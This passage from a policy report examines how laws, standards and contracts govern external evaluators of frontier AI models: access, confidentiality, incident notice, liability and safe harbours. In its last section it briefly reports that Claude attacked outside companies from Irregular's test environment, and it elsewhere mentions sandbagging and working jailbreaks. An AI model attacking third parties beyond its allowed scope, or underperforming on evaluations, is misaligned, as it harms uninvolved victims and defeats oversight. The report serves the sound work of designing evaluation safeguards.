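| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | The same, unredacted and on request |
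| Security rules | The developer may require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking | Must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Limits on access | Not among the required contents of the report | The report must describe any that matter |
| Frequency | Every year | A report at least every six months |

The rules for verifiers are better designed than those for auditors. A verifier can object that a restriction is broader than necessary and must tell readers about any important restriction that remains. The bill gives auditors neither protection. A ban on note-taking is a particular problem because it could leave the developer with the only record of what the auditor saw. The developer could instead let auditors take notes on a company device and check the notes for secrets before they leave the building.

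A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it refused an auditor access. Ten days would cost at most $10 million, or 0.2% of $5 billion. A very large developer might rather pay this than reveal something damaging, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

The bill would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights within 72 hours. A thief who used an evaluator's key to query a helpful-only model would not necessarily have accessed the weights, so the developer might not have to report the theft unless serious harm followed. Under the bill, sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer could give evaluators an early version without first publishing the safety report required at release.

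California has passed two laws on who may act as a third-party AI evaluator. The governor signed the first on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

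A press release from the California State Senate describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. It may help developers find competent verifiers, but it probably doesn't give verifiers the right to enter a company that doesn't want them. An early version of the bill gave developers more reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. The summary of the enacted version no longer includes this presumption.

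Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

AEF-1, a standard published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. One condition, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is that evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator looking for sandbagging could use this condition to argue that access to the model's answers alone is not enough. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies exactly when each kind of access is necessary. They still expect a shared standard to save time, because evaluators and developers would have fewer terms to negotiate.

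The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* rate confidence in an audit, not the auditors' access. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as unachievable for now. It suggests that only part of the audit team should see very sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests having an AI model summarise material that the developer can't share directly, though auditors would then need a way to check that the summary had left out nothing important.

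*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for continuous automated monitoring, but of the developer's systems. This should show readers of an audit when a later change to a safeguard means the auditor's conclusion may no longer hold, but it would not reveal a thief using the auditor's account.

An assurance level or a test of sufficient access does not specify when to disable an account or which events to log, so the developer and the evaluator have to settle those details themselves, usually in a contract.

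### What an evaluation contract settles

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* treats contracts as one layer of protection alongside technical and physical measures. A contract can't stop a thief, but it can settle in advance who must do what after a theft. For the ten-day classifier test, the main clauses might look like this:

| Clause | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agreed list of permissions forms part of the contract, and only two named people can change it |
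| Confidentiality | Covers classifier scores and working jailbreaks, but not the fact that the developer refused a request |
| Security checks | Before day one, the evaluator shows that its testers use registered laptops and physical security keys |
| Incident notice | A phone call within four hours and a written report within two days |
| Data deletion | The evaluator deletes dangerous answers after 30 days and keeps scores and logs for two years |
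| Publication review | The developer has 15 business days to request redactions, and silence counts as approval |
| Liability | A cap that the evaluator's insurance can cover, except for deliberate misuse |

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its own agreements, which are stricter on confidentiality and publication. Confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work, and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator may publish non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI approves it in writing. The excerpts set no deadline for this approval.

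A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the planned publication date. Results from a version that is later released to customers are therefore easier to publish than results from a helpful-only model, which does not reach customers. Under another excerpt, the evaluator must keep information confidential for two years after OpenAI discloses it, and must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. A jailbreak may be no use to an attacker after two years, but a training method could still be a trade secret.

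The broad definition of confidential information could also keep readers from learning the limits of a test. If OpenAI refused access to a monitor's records, the evaluator might need permission to mention the refusal, or even to say that its contract excluded the question. The terms allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but that exception would not cover a voluntary warning to a regulator. An evaluator could ask for a clause that lets it report an urgent danger to a named government body without approval.

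OpenAI's terms require evaluators to do whatever is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information. That gives a small evaluator some flexibility, but after a theft, OpenAI and the evaluator may disagree about what was reasonable. A list of specific checks would be easier to enforce. The published excerpts contain no clauses on incident notice, data deletion or liability, although the full agreements may.

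Contracts need a deadline for evaluators to notify developers of incidents, because a developer's own reporting deadline can depend on when it is notified. UK AISI told OpenAI about its July incident six days after discovering it. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it learns that its model was involved. If an evaluator took six days to tell the developer and the developer then used all five of its own, the regulator would hear about the breach 11 days after the evaluator discovered it. A four-hour notification deadline in the contract would reduce that to about five days.

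The deletion clause should have an exception for incidents, because the Code requires developers to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

Liability is harder to settle, because the damage could far exceed what the evaluator can pay. Suppose a thief uses a tester's token to cause $50 million of damage, and the evaluator is a non-profit with an annual budget of $2 million. Unlimited liability would bankrupt the evaluator without covering the damage, and the risk might leave only large consulting firms willing to do the work. A cap on liability avoids this but leaves the developer with more of the cost. That is defensible, since the developer chose to issue the token and can limit what it gives access to. The contract only divides the cost between the developer and the evaluator, so a victim can still sue either of them.

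### Safe harbour and the log

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Without one, a developer could ban or sue an evaluator who found an embarrassing jailbreak. The EU Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who test a model already on the market. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

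The Code's rules on pre-release evaluations contain no such promise, even though the evaluators may see more sensitive versions of the model. Evaluators should ask for that promise in their contracts.

A log of authorised actions matters because several of these conditions depend on the tester's intent, which is hard to prove later. In the ten-day test, the original permission excluded the helpful-only model. Someone who later found 200 queries to it from the lead tester's account might suspect misuse. The log would link those queries to the written approval that the developer's head of security gave on day six. Both sides should keep copies of such approvals, even if the evaluator has not allowed the developer to store its prompts.

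The log also has to record what the tester was not allowed to do. UK AISI gave its agents internet access without telling them what was off limits online, so even a complete record of their actions would not have shown what the institute had meant to prohibit.

A developer's promise binds only the developer. The companies that Claude attacked from Irregular's test environment had made no such promise, so a safe harbour in Anthropic's contract would not have stopped them from suing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore asks policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours. These would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and should still leave victims someone to hold responsible. An evaluator that left an internet connection open by mistake might not meet the best-practice condition.
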